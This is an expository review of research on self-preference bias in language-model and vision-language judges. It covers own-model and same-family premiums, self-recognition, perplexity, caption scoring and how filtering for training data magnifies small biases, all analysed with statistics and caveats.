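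Another weakness of the film comparison is that a model given only a film's title and year has to recall the plot, so its summary may differ from Wikipedia's in content as well as wording. The product descriptions are a better test of wording, although the sellers' text may include useful details that GPT-4 left out of its feature list.

### Little sign of a premium for the judge's own text

Laurito and colleagues mainly compared models with people. Żatuchin rebuilt their three matrices from the public files, with 21,828 valid choices, and estimated the own-model premium, γ. It was +0.013 on products, −0.010 on abstracts and +0.054 on films. Pooled over all three, it was +0.019 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.046, p = 0.14).

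For products, judges chose their own descriptions 78.8% of the time and other models' descriptions 77.5% of the time. Across five generators and three kinds of text, the judge that most favoured a generator's text was the generator itself in 4 of 15 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance.

This doesn't prove that the premium is zero. Żatuchin's simulations put the smallest pooled premium that the data would probably have revealed at 0.034, and a one-sided upper bound at 0.042. The data can therefore rule out a pooled premium above about 4 points, but not a smaller one. The film matrix is much noisier, and its interval runs up to 0.121.

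The cells of the matrices varied about four times as much as random variation in individual choices would explain. In one bad case, three runs of GPT-3.5 judging GPT-4's film summaries gave win shares of 0.54, 0.66 and 0.70, while the number of invalid replies rose from 22 to 94 to 142. When Żatuchin ignored this extra variation and treated each choice as separate evidence, the pooled own-model term came out 3.9 standard errors above zero, a misleadingly significant result. Collecting more choices per cell doesn't remove this noise. A test with five models and 200 choices per cell would detect a true premium of 0.05 in 66% of cases. Using 3,000 choices per cell would raise that only to 85%, while using eight models with 200 choices per cell would raise it to 86%.

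The result covers five models, none released after 2024, so it may not hold for current judges. Żatuchin also runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether models share the same taste. The paper discloses this interest, and anyone can recompute the figures from the public counts.

Żatuchin found a much larger premium in a matrix that Tan and colleagues published in 2024. In their experiment, four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model. Żatuchin used the judge's bias towards the model-written passage instead of the win share, and found a γ of +0.148. The p-value of 0.042 is the lowest possible with four models.

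The four models were two from OpenAI and two versions of Llama 2. The bias averaged 0.595 for passages the judge had written itself, 0.555 for a sibling's passages and 0.393 for those of the other family, so most of the extra bias towards a judge's own passages also applies to its sibling's. A model that writes a passage to answer a question will usually include the answer it would already give, so it may later rely on that passage because the content matches that answer, rather than because it wrote the passage. The product descriptions largely avoid this problem because they all start from the same features.

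In a filter meant to catch factual errors, though, favouring text that agrees with the judge's own beliefs would be harmful in itself, because the judge would tend to pass the mistakes it would have made.

### Preference within a model family

Laurito's data contain only one pair of models from the same family, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Żatuchin's estimate for that pair is slightly negative (−0.022), but it uses only two cells per matrix and has almost no statistical power.

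Awuni and colleagues designed their experiment so that judges from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families never judged their own text. For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared answers from each pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments.

As in the invented example, looking at one judge at a time is misleading, because the gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and for other families' answers closely tracks how strong each family's answers are (correlation 0.95). The gap was 16.0 points for the Qwen judge and −0.4 for the Yi judge, which makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others, a same-family lift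 of 7.6 points in both cases. The lift is 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama, and the average across the four families is 6.7 (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

To check whether quality explained why Qwen judges favoured Qwen answers, annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Adding the human verdicts to the regression should have shrunk the same-family coefficient if the judges were responding to qualities that people also see, but it rose from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the two annotators whose labels the team used agreed on only two thirds of the pairs, so their verdicts could have missed some difference in quality.

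The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. In 55.4% of comparisons the judge picked a different winner after the answers swapped places, and the team counted these as ties, which shrinks any measured preference. The lift was 21.1 points among the remaining pairs, but a disproportionate share of those pairs came from judges that changed their pick less often, such as Qwen, so this figure doesn't simply correct for the ties. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the overall lift from 6.7 to 3.7 points.

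According to Żatuchin's summary, Philipp and colleagues (2026) had nine models judge clinical answers, with physicians as the reference, and also found that judges favoured their siblings, by 6.6 points within the GPT line and 11.5 points within the Gemma line.

These lifts are compatible with the very small own-model premium in Laurito's data. There, judges compared each model text with a human one that carried roughly the same facts. In Awuni's experiment, they compared answers from two models, which could differ in content, length and layout. None of these teams ran both kinds of comparison on the same texts, so it's unclear which difference matters most. For now, the shared preference for model-written text looks like the main concern when a filter chooses between human and model text. When all the candidates come from models, it seems to matter more whether the judge and the writer belong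 to the same model family.

### Does the judge recognise its own writing?

One explanation of self-preference is that a judge favours its own text because it recognises it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. This correlation fits the explanation, but it would also appear if some other property of the text, such as being easy for the model to predict, made the model more likely both to recognise it and to prefer it.

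Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found very little self-recognition in ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts and answered, for each one, whether it had written the text and which of the ten models had.

When asked whether they had written a text, the ten models were right on average 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for long ones. A model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. When asked which model had written the text, their accuracy was between 10% and 11%, and guessing would give 10%. At least half of the models never named themselves. The ten models attributed 94% of the short texts and 97.7% of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of them.

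Some of these failures concern whether a model will claim authorship. GPT-5 reasoned in one case that it should not claim authorship without being certain, and in another that GPT-5 had not been released yet. A model could therefore respond to something familiar in its own text without reporting that it wrote it. Comparing two texts may also be easier than identifying one in isolation. Bai and colleagues' results weaken the idea that judges knowingly pick out their own work, but do not rule out a response to familiarity.

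*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tested what happens when a judge is simply told that the work is its own. Ten recent models each picked 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a pool of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and the models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7. No model wrote a story, so the wording of the items gave no clue to which model had chosen them.

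A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, five times the rate of guessing. Yet after the researchers excluded two unreliable judges, the others showed no preference for their own selections when the selections were unlabelled. A recognisable pattern of choices is evidently not enough to produce self-preference, at least for this unusual task.

For the labelled part of the experiment, the researchers took 40 pairs per judge in which its own selection and another model's had received nearly the same score. They presented every selection on its own, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". The average scores were:

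| Actual source | Label: own | Label: another model |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the score by about 0.4 points, and the actual source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. This evidence is causal because the researchers changed the label while keeping the selection the same.

Compared with their scores without labels, the judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own and lower scores to text labelled as another model's.

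A judge rates an output more highly when it identifies the output as its own, but Bai and colleagues found that judges seldom do this correctly without help. Explicit self-recognition is therefore a poor explanation for bias in a filter that shows the judge only the text. It could matter if the prompt includes information about the author, for instance in a file name or metadata field.

Unlike the label "your own", a real model name carries a reputation. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, naming the writers of medical answers slightly reduced self-preference. The models in *Know Thyself?* tended to associate good writing with GPT and Claude. According to *Self- and Other-Labels*, Saraf and colleagues (2025) found that the label "Claude" raised scores from several companies' judges, while "Gemini" lowered them. Experiments with real names therefore can't easily separate self-preference from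 a judge's bias for or against a brand.

### Text that is easy to predict

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a judge would favour its own text even without recognising it.

One study tested eight judges on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It agreed with the human voter 94.5% of the time when the voter had preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when the voter had preferred the rival's. The study used the difference between these rates, 0.52, as its measure of bias.

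That measure probably exaggerates the bias of models that write well. GPT-4's answers had won 1,960 of these 2,238 votes. When such a strong model loses a single person's vote, its answer may well have been the better one, so even an impartial judge would often disagree with the voter. Conversely, the measure probably understates the bias of weak models, which may be why three of the weaker models in the study appeared to underrate themselves.

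To test the perplexity explanation, the team took six openly available models and calculated how much easier one answer in each pair was for the judge to predict than the other. They then compared the judge's choices with the human votes at each level of that difference. Four of the six judges favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given gap in perplexity, it made little difference whether these four had written one of the answers. Newer Llama models, which had written none of the answers, also favoured predictable text more than people did.

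OpenAI does not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4, so the test leaves out the judge with the largest measured bias. The evidence is also correlational. Predictable answers may differ from unpredictable ones in clarity, length or topic, and a judge may be reacting to one of those.

Awuni and colleagues found a similar association across model families. When they added the judge's own probabilities for the two answers to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%, but remained significant. They decline to interpret the 61% as the share of the family effect that predictability causes. Adding a variable to this type of regression can change the other coefficients for purely mathematical reasons, and shared training data could make text from a model in the judge's family both easier for the judge to predict and more appealing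 to it. The probabilities also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. Awuni and colleagues say a direct test would vary how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed, which neither team has done.

A preference for low-perplexity text, which a model can predict easily, could in principle explain all the preferences at once. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) measured perplexity for two Llama 3.1 models on answers to the same questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the median was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on other models' answers and 7.04 on human answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the medians were 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44. A judge with this preference would rank its own answers first, then other models' answers, then people's.

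Predictability explains the relative sizes of the two preferences less well. On a logarithmic scale, the perplexity gap between a model's own text and other models' text is about two thirds as large as the gap between other models' text and human text. If a judge's support rose steadily with predictability, the own-model premium in Laurito's experiment should have been a large fraction of the shared preference. On products, the premium was 1.3 points, while models chose GPT-4's descriptions 53 points more often than people did. This comparison is rough, because nobody measured perplexity on the product descriptions and support for model text may level off near 100%. But it is a reason to doubt that predictability explains everything, and to look for something that model-written texts share and human texts lack.

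### Rewriting the answers

Experiments that change the text can bring us closer to identifying what causes the bias. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in each pair in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and then measured the bias again with their DBG score. They removed DeepSeek from the panel of gold judges for this test.

The bias fell but did not disappear. For two Llama models without chat training, the attractive style reduced the DBG score from 18.7 to 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and from 3.3 to 1.4 at 70 billion. With the humorous style, the score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72-billion-parameter version. With 500 questions per comparison, the changes for the two large models could be noise, but the 11.5-point drop for the smaller Llama is less likely to be.

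Rewriting the answers is an intervention, so it supports the claim that something in the wording causes part of the measured bias. It is less clear which feature of the wording is responsible, because rewriting changes style and perplexity together. It replaces the judge's favourite phrases, and it also turns both answers into DeepSeek text, which presumably removes the judge's advantage in predicting its own text.

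The rewriting may also have made the two answers more equal in quality. That would lower a poor judge's DBG score even if its preferences stayed the same, because a judge that guesses is closer to the panel when the panel's verdict is closer to 50%. To check that the answers kept their meaning, Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of them before and after rewriting, which overlapped. The overlap suggests that the topics stayed the same, but the plot wouldn't reveal a corrected mistake or a missing caveat.

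### Retraining the judge

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned two models from different companies, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same collection of conversations, UltraChat-200k, with the same settings. When the two fine-tuned models judged each other's answers, their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points. The companies' own chat versions of these models scored 6.1 and 7.6. The paper also lists scores of 10.5 and 2.1 under the names of the chat versions, but these most likely belong to the models before any chat training.

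If those figures do belong to the untrained models, Llama's bias fell sharply and Qwen's hardly changed. Llama's drop is consistent with training data playing a role, since two models that learn from the same conversations should write more similar answers and apply more similar standards. However, the team didn't train the models on two different collections of the same size, so it's unclear whether sharing the data reduced the bias or whether this particular fine-tuning would have reduced it anyway.

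The same team examined attention in two Llama judges and found that each gave its own answers more attention than the other judge gave them. Attention determines how strongly each word influences a language model's processing of the other words. More attention to an answer does not necessarily mean a more favourable verdict, and the team did not alter the attention to see whether the verdict would change, so this finding is also correlational.

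Schaffelder and Gatt tested different judges on the same texts. They took about 15,000 questions with human-written answers and fine-tuned Llama judges on the human answers, on answers by a single Llama model, or on a mixture that included answers by four different models. The judges then compared summaries of 100 news articles. Each article had one human summary and four by models, including the original Llama, and the judges saw every pair in both orders.

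The table shows two differences in a judge's average support for the summaries. "Llama's lead" is support for Llama's summaries minus support for the others. "Models' lead" is support for all model-written summaries minus support for human ones. Ranges appear where the team trained the 70B judge on answers from generators of several sizes.

| Judge's extra training | 8B: Llama's lead | 8B: models' lead | 70B: Llama's lead | 70B: models' lead |
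|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.258 | 0.558 | 0.238 | 0.620 |
| Answers by one Llama model | 0.193 | 0.368 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.598 to 0.613 |
| Answers by four models | 0.159 | 0.309 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.488 to 0.613 |
| Human answers | −0.013 | −0.013 | 0.060 | 0.498 |

Every judge read the same summaries, so the training must have changed the leads. Training on human answers reduced Llama's lead the most in both judges, and answers from a mixture of generators reduced it somewhat more than answers from a single one. Human answers also reduced the models' lead the most in the 8B judge, but in the 70B judge, answers by four small models reduced it slightly more, to 0.488.

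After training on human answers, the 8B judge chose every generator's summaries almost exactly half the time, which isn't clearly an improvement. An unbiased judge could do that if all the summaries were equally good, but so could a judge that had lost the ability to tell them apart. Schaffelder and Gatt had no human ratings of the summaries that would show which was the case.

The 70B judge could clearly still tell the summaries apart, so its results are more informative. Llama's lead fell from 0.238 to 0.060. However, the paper's formula seems to allow human summaries among "the others". If they are included, a judge that treated all four models alike but never chose a human summary would still give Llama a lead of 0.156, so much of the original 0.238 would reflect a preference for model summaries in general. Even then, the fall to 0.060 would mean that the judge favoured Llama less after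 retraining, because it still rejected most of the human summaries.

The fall may have happened because the summaries were less familiar to the retrained judges. Llama's summaries came from the original model, and a judge trained on human answers no longer writes like that model. The retrained 8B Llama's answers had a mean perplexity of 2.68 under the original model, compared with 1.30 for the original's own answers. The perplexity of the summaries under each retrained judge would have been a more direct test, but Schaffelder and Gatt didn't report it.

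The preference for model-written text was much harder to reduce. With four model summaries and one human summary per article, the models' lead can't exceed 0.625, so the original 70B judge's lead of 0.620 was almost the maximum. That lead corresponds to an average probability of about 0.4% of choosing the human summary. Training on human answers raised this probability to about 10%, and training on answers by four small models raised it to about 11%.

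## Testing vision-language models that judge captions and images

Vision-language models show self-preference when they score captions, even though they can check each caption against the image, which should leave less room for wording to influence the score. It is much less clear whether they also favour images from their own developer's image generator. The little evidence available suggests a small effect or none.

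### Twelve models score one another's captions

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 vision-language models each write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images from nocaps, a standard captioning dataset, for a total of 54,000 captions. Every model then scored every caption from 0 to 100, once with only the image and once with ten human-written captions as references. The resulting dataset, SelfEval-Cap, contains 1,296,000 scores, which the team rescaled to between 0 and 1.

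The team calls its measure Philautia-Eval, after the Greek word for self-love. It has four steps:

1. Average each judge's scores for each generator's captions. This gives a matrix Φ with 12 rows for the generators and 12 columns for the judges.
2. Standardise by judge: z_ij = (Φ_ij − mean of column j) ÷ standard deviation of column j. This removes differences in strictness, which were large. With references, DeepSeek-VL2 gave an average of 0.819 and Molmo only 0.490.
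3. Standardise by generator: φ_ij = (z_ij − mean of row i) ÷ standard deviation of row i. This removes the part of a generator's score that the judges agree on.
4. Read the diagonal, where each model judges itself. The value φ_ii is the model's "philautia score".

This example reuses the invented models A, B and C and treats their figures as caption scores. The table shows each model's score for its own text at each step.

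| Model | Average score for its own text | After standardising by judge | After standardising by generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.62 | −0.65 | 1.21 |

A's high score for itself shrinks because the other two judges rate A's text almost as highly. C rates its own text below its average rating, but the other judges rate it even lower. A is also the least biased judge under the additive model, which reports bias in points, while Philautia-Eval divides it by how much the judges disagree about the generator.

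### All 12 scores are positive

| Model | Philautia score with references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.36 | 1.26 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 2.16 | 1.09 |
| Eagle2-9B | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.37 | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 1.19 | 1.83 |
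| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | above 0 | 1.26 |

Every model rated its own captions higher, relative to the other judges, than expected without self-preference. If the 12 self-preference values were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all 12 would be positive about once in 4,096 tries. They aren't fully independent, so the true odds are somewhat different, but chance is still a poor explanation.

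The models' ranking by self-preference score is less reliable than the signs of their scores. Koyama and colleagues describe GPT-4o as having relatively little self-preference bias, and when the judges had reference captions, only Qwen2.5-VL scored lower. Without references, Molmo and Eagle2 also scored lower than GPT-4o, and three other models were within 0.04 of it. Many large image collections have no trusted reference captions, so the scores without references are more relevant to filtering.

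Giving judges human captions as references lowered the philautia score for four models, including GPT-4o, and raised it for six. Among the 11 models with both values, the average was 1.75 with references and 1.48 without. This doesn't mean that references made the bias worse, because if they brought the judges closer together, the same gap in raw scores would produce a larger philautia score.

### What a score of 3 means

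A philautia score counts standard deviations across judges, so it measures how far a model's judgment is from the other judges' relative to their usual disagreement. Suppose 11 judges give a generator the same standardised score and the twelfth judge, the generator itself, gives a higher one. The philautia score is then √11, about 3.32, however large the gap is.

With 12 judges, no score can exceed √11, or about 3.32. The 12 values in a row must sum to zero and their squares must sum to 12. If one value is x, the other 11 sum to −x, and their squares sum to at least x²/11. So x² + x²/11 ≤ 12, which gives x ≤ √11. InternVL's 3.02 is close to this maximum, so the gap between its rating of its own captions and the other judges' ratings is large relative to the differences among those judges. But we can't tell from the score alone whether InternVL overrates its captions by one point in 100 or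 by twenty.

A filter compares raw scores with a threshold, so its operator needs to know the gap in points. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate for one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average of 0.80 and all captions an average of 0.761. If both averages come from the same setting, Gemini scored its own captions about 4 points above its overall average on the 100-point scale, and some of that gap may exist because its captions were better.

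A single outlying judge can also lower another model's self-preference score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so low that its entry in Qwen's row was −3.25, the lowest in the matrix. The squared entries in each row must sum to 12, and this one accounted for 10.6, so the other 11 had to be small. Those 11 had a mean of +0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which puts Qwen's score for itself, 0.49, about 0.93 standard deviations above their mean. Koyama and colleagues got 0.934 when they removed LLaVA-1.5. Qwen had looked like the least biased model largely because LLaVA-1.5 rated its captions so low.

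More fundamentally, Philautia-Eval uses the other judges' judgements as its standard of quality, so it can count a difference in taste as bias, as the ranking of medical answers could. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for text judges, includes the kind of control that Philautia-Eval lacks. It measures how far a judge's preference for a related generator exceeds the preference in human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points (95% interval 8.4 to 11.5).

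SelfEval-Cap has human captions but no human ratings of the models' captions. Koyama and colleagues compared three of the judges with human raters on other caption collections, mainly to test Pomms, an ensemble that brought the philautia scores much closer to zero. On Nebula, a set of about 33,000 human-rated captions, InternVL's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.541 and GPT-4o's was 0.561. InternVL had the most extreme self-preference, yet it looked nearly as good as GPT-4o in this ordinary validation, where judges don't grade their own captions.

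### The beekeeper who wasn't there

Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned one image as showing beehives and a beekeeper, but the image showed pieces of wood and no beekeeper. Most judges scored this caption below their own average, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000. DeepSeek-VL2 gave 0.940 to one of its own captions, which mistook a bow for a blowgun, and LLaVA-1.5 gave 0.932 to one of its own, which mistook rice crispy balls for marshmallows.

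The team chose these examples to illustrate the bias, so they don't show how common such cases are. A simpler explanation is that a model that mistakes wood for beehives when writing a caption may repeat the mistake when judging, and would then approve a caption mentioning a beekeeper whoever wrote it. Giving Gemini another model's caption with the same error would test this, as Roytburg and colleagues did with wrong answers to text questions. The false caption passes the filter either way, but the remedy depends on the cause, because a different judge might catch a misreading that no change to Gemini's instructions would fix.

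Gemini may also have favoured the detail. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues) found that judges have an informativeness bias, meaning that they often favour the more informative answer even when they can recognise that it conflicts with the image. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared two descriptions of a dog beside a bench, one of which included an invented inscription on the bench. The judge rejected the description with the inscription in English, but in French it preferred that description and praised the additional detail.

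Some judges barely use the image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had models score answers to questions about images, then score them again with each image replaced by a black rectangle. A judge that relies on the image should lower its score sharply. The table shows the average drop as a share of the largest possible drop, along with the result when an unrelated image replaced the original.

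| Judge | Drop with a black image | Drop with an unrelated image |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 68% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the judges that relied more on the image, so in the beehive case it more likely misread the image or favored its own caption than ignored the image. A judge like GPT-4.1 mini scores captions almost as if they were plain text, so any preference for familiar wording has more influence on its scores. Koyama and colleagues suspect that this preference causes the bias they found, but they did not measure perplexity to test this.

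### Families of captioning models

Four of the 12 captioning models are built on a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. In nine of the 12 cells where one of these models judges another, the value was positive. If the signs were random, a group would have nine or more positive cells about 7% of the time, so this is only mild evidence. But Koyama and colleagues also counted the positive cells in all 495 possible groups of four models, and the Qwen group had the second-highest count.

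LLaVA-1.5 also favoured its successors. Without references, its standardised scores were 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and its connector, the component that passes image information to the language model. It is also built on a smaller version of the same language model, Vicuna, so it's hard to say which shared part matters. LLaVA-OneVision has a Qwen base and a different image encoder, but it learned partly from captions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model, so inherited training data is a plausible cause of LLaVA-1.5's preference for it.

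Shared ancestry doesn't explain every pattern. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other's captions although they come from different companies. Koyama and colleagues couldn't identify the reason because the companies don't disclose enough about their training data. A filter operator who chooses a judge from another developer may therefore still get one that favours the model that wrote the captions.

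### Answers to questions about images

There is little evidence on self-preference in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about a picture. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) reported that models tended to score their own answers higher. GPT-4V, for example, consistently emphasised privacy and, judging by its own standard, gave higher scores on privacy-related questions. This is consistent with a model writing and judging by the same values, though some of the higher scores may have been deserved.

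*EduIllustrate* (2026) more recently compared Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5 as judges of illustrated explanations for students. Gemini gave its own explanations 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave them 79.6%, a gap of 9.2 points. GPT-5 gave its own 81.8%, while Gemini gave them about 61%, a gap of 20.6 points. GPT-5 ranked itself first, and Gemini ranked GPT-5 last. The researchers concluded that Gemini had the smaller self-preference and chose it as their main judge.

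Those four numbers aren't enough to justify that choice. If GPT-5 is a more generous judge than Gemini by 5.7 points, both models have the same self-preference, 14.9 points. If the difference in generosity is larger, Gemini is the more biased model. Only the average of 14.9 doesn't depend on how generous each judge is, and even that could include a real difference in taste.

### Pictures from the judge's own developer

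OpenAI, Google and Alibaba all make both image generators and vision-language judges, so a GPT judge might favour GPT-Image pictures, as text judges favour answers from models in the same family. Two recent benchmarks contain enough scores to check this roughly, although neither team designed its benchmark for this.

*VIF-Bench* (2026) tests whether image generators can combine several reference pictures with visual instructions such as arrows and layout boxes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B scored the same images on a ten-point scale. The table averages the scores of the two generators from each developer.

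| Images by | GPT-5 as judge | Gemini as judge | Qwen3-VL as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-Image-1 and 1.5) | 7.52 | 7.63 | 8.90 |
| Google (Nano Banana and Nano Banana Pro) | 7.17 | 6.93 | 8.16 |
| Alibaba (Qwen-Image 2509 and 2511) | 4.31 | 4.57 | 4.90 |

Gemini preferred OpenAI's images to Google's by 0.70 points, twice as much as GPT-5 did. The same-family premium for these two companies is −0.17 points, slightly in the opposite direction from favouritism. Qwen3-VL was the most generous judge, but it was more generous to the other companies' images than to Alibaba's. GPT-5 and Gemini also both gave Nano Banana Pro the highest marks for following visual instructions, and both marked it down for leaving the arrows and boxes in the finished picture.

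The second benchmark, *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), uses lists of yes-or-no questions instead of overall scores. Gemini 3 Pro, the usual judge, gave OpenAI's two newest generators and Google's two the same average score, 83.2%. GPT-5.4 gave OpenAI's images 80.8% and Google's 79.8%. On average, the two judges favoured their own family by about half a point out of 100. This is little evidence of favouritism, because when the team repeated one group of tasks three times, scores for the same generator varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 points. The team concludes that differences between the generators matter much more than family membership.

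Both comparisons could miss some favouritism. In the second benchmark, Gemini wrote the questions, and GPT-5.4 answered the same ones. If Gemini's questions tend to cover things that Google's generators do well, changing the judge won't reveal it. The team also collected human answers for 800 images, and Gemini's and GPT-5.4's answers each matched the human ones on about 85% of the questions. None of those images came from OpenAI, though, and an overall agreement rate wouldn't show whether Gemini's errors favoured Google. More generally, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) found that a judge's agreement with people did not fully predict whether irrelevant cues, such as the order of the images, could change its verdict on edited images.

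A company's judge and its image generator may also share very little, which would leave no reason to expect self-preference. Unified models are a closer match to the text experiments, because the same model both makes and interprets images. *UniEval* (2025) compared unified models with a separate model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at answering questions about the unified models' images. The unified models generally did better. They may be better at interpreting their own images, or they may be answering based on what the images were supposed to show, which would lead them to approve their own failed images when used as judges. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

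Two judges can make the same mistake about an image that neither of them generated. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares two ways to get a better image. One draws 16 images and has a vision-language model pick the best, and the other improves the generator with reinforcement learning and draws one. People saw a clear gap between the results, but the study's vision-language judge missed much of it because it passed many of the wrong images that the picker had selected. A second judge from another model family made the same kind of error, though it was smaller and clear in only one of two checks, at 5.8 points (interval 1.0 to 10.6). Picking the best of 16 selects for images that a vision-language model wrongly approves, and a filter that keeps only the highest-scoring images does the same on a larger scale.

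## Filtering text for training with a model

In the opening example, the team kept the top fifth of the answers, and a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations gave model A about 60% of them. Developers who filter web text often keep much less than a fifth, and with a stricter cut, the same bonus gives the favored model a larger share of the text that is kept.

### How a strict cut magnifies a small bias

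The table extends the example to other cuts, with A and B still each supplying half of the pool. The figures are calculated from an invented bonus, not from experimental data.

| Share of the pool kept | Share of A's texts kept | Share of B's texts kept | A's share of the kept data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 44.0% | 56% |
| 20% | 24.2% | 15.8% | 60% |
| 5% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 69% |

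To get a row, one first finds the threshold t at which the right share of the pool passes:

share kept = ½ × [Q(t − 0.3) + Q(t)]

Q(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies above x. A's share of the kept data is Q(t − 0.3) ÷ [Q(t − 0.3) + Q(t)]. At the 20% cut, t is about 1.0, so B's texts pass if their quality is above 1.0 and A's pass if it is above 0.7. At the 1% cut, the limits are 2.5 and 2.2. The same 0.3 gap gives A a larger advantage at the stricter cut, because each further step up in quality leaves a smaller fraction of the texts. Among texts exactly at the threshold, A's outnumber B's by 1.3 to 1 at the 20% cut and by 2 to 1 at the 1% cut.

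A judge that gives its own text a bonus of 0.3 would pick that text in about 58% of pairs of equal quality, 8 points more than an unbiased judge would. Awuni and colleagues measured a lift of 6.7 points for text from the judge's own model family, and *PRIMEAPE* measured GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers at 10.0 points. Pairwise verdicts don't convert exactly into scores, so these results show only that 0.3 is a reasonable size to assume for some judges.

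The same bonus also has a larger effect when the candidates are close in quality. On a five-point scale, a bonus of 0.15 points is 0.3 standard deviations if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the worst texts have already been removed and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.25, the same bonus is 0.6 standard deviations, and A's share of the top 20% rises from 60% to about 70%. A also gains when it supplies less than half of the pool. With a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations, if a tenth of the texts are A's, they make up 19% of the top 1%.

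The average quality of the kept texts falls by just 0.02 standard deviations at the 20% cut and 0.03 at the 1% cut, because the B texts that drop out are only slightly better than the A texts that replace them. In this example, the damage is almost entirely to the mix of A and B texts. The next model is trained on more of A's phrasing, topic choices and mistakes, and the shift could grow if that model writes the next pool.

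The calculation assumes that A judges quality perfectly apart from a constant bonus, which isn't true of real judges. In disputes over mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B usually preferred its own wrong answer, so its errors were concentrated on the texts that a filter should remove. Errors like these would lower average quality by more than 0.03.

### What web-text classifiers learn from

The small classifiers that filter web text can pick up a bias only from their training examples. For FineWeb-Edu, these were pages that Llama 3 had scored. Other developers skip the scores and train a classifier to tell a set of good documents from ordinary web pages.

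DCLM, another public collection of filtered web text, uses this second method. Its good documents come from OpenHermes-2.5, which consists mostly of synthetic instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. IBM's GneissWeb, a collection of about 10 trillion tokens, relies more heavily on machine-written examples. Its filter combines the DCLM classifier with one built for GneissWeb, trained on 200,000 good and 200,000 bad documents (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025). Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, wrote 190,000 of the good documents as textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles for a collection called Cosmopedia. The other 10,000 were web pages that a larger Mixtral model scored at least 4 out of 5 for educational value. The bad documents were web pages that the larger model scored 2 or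 lower.

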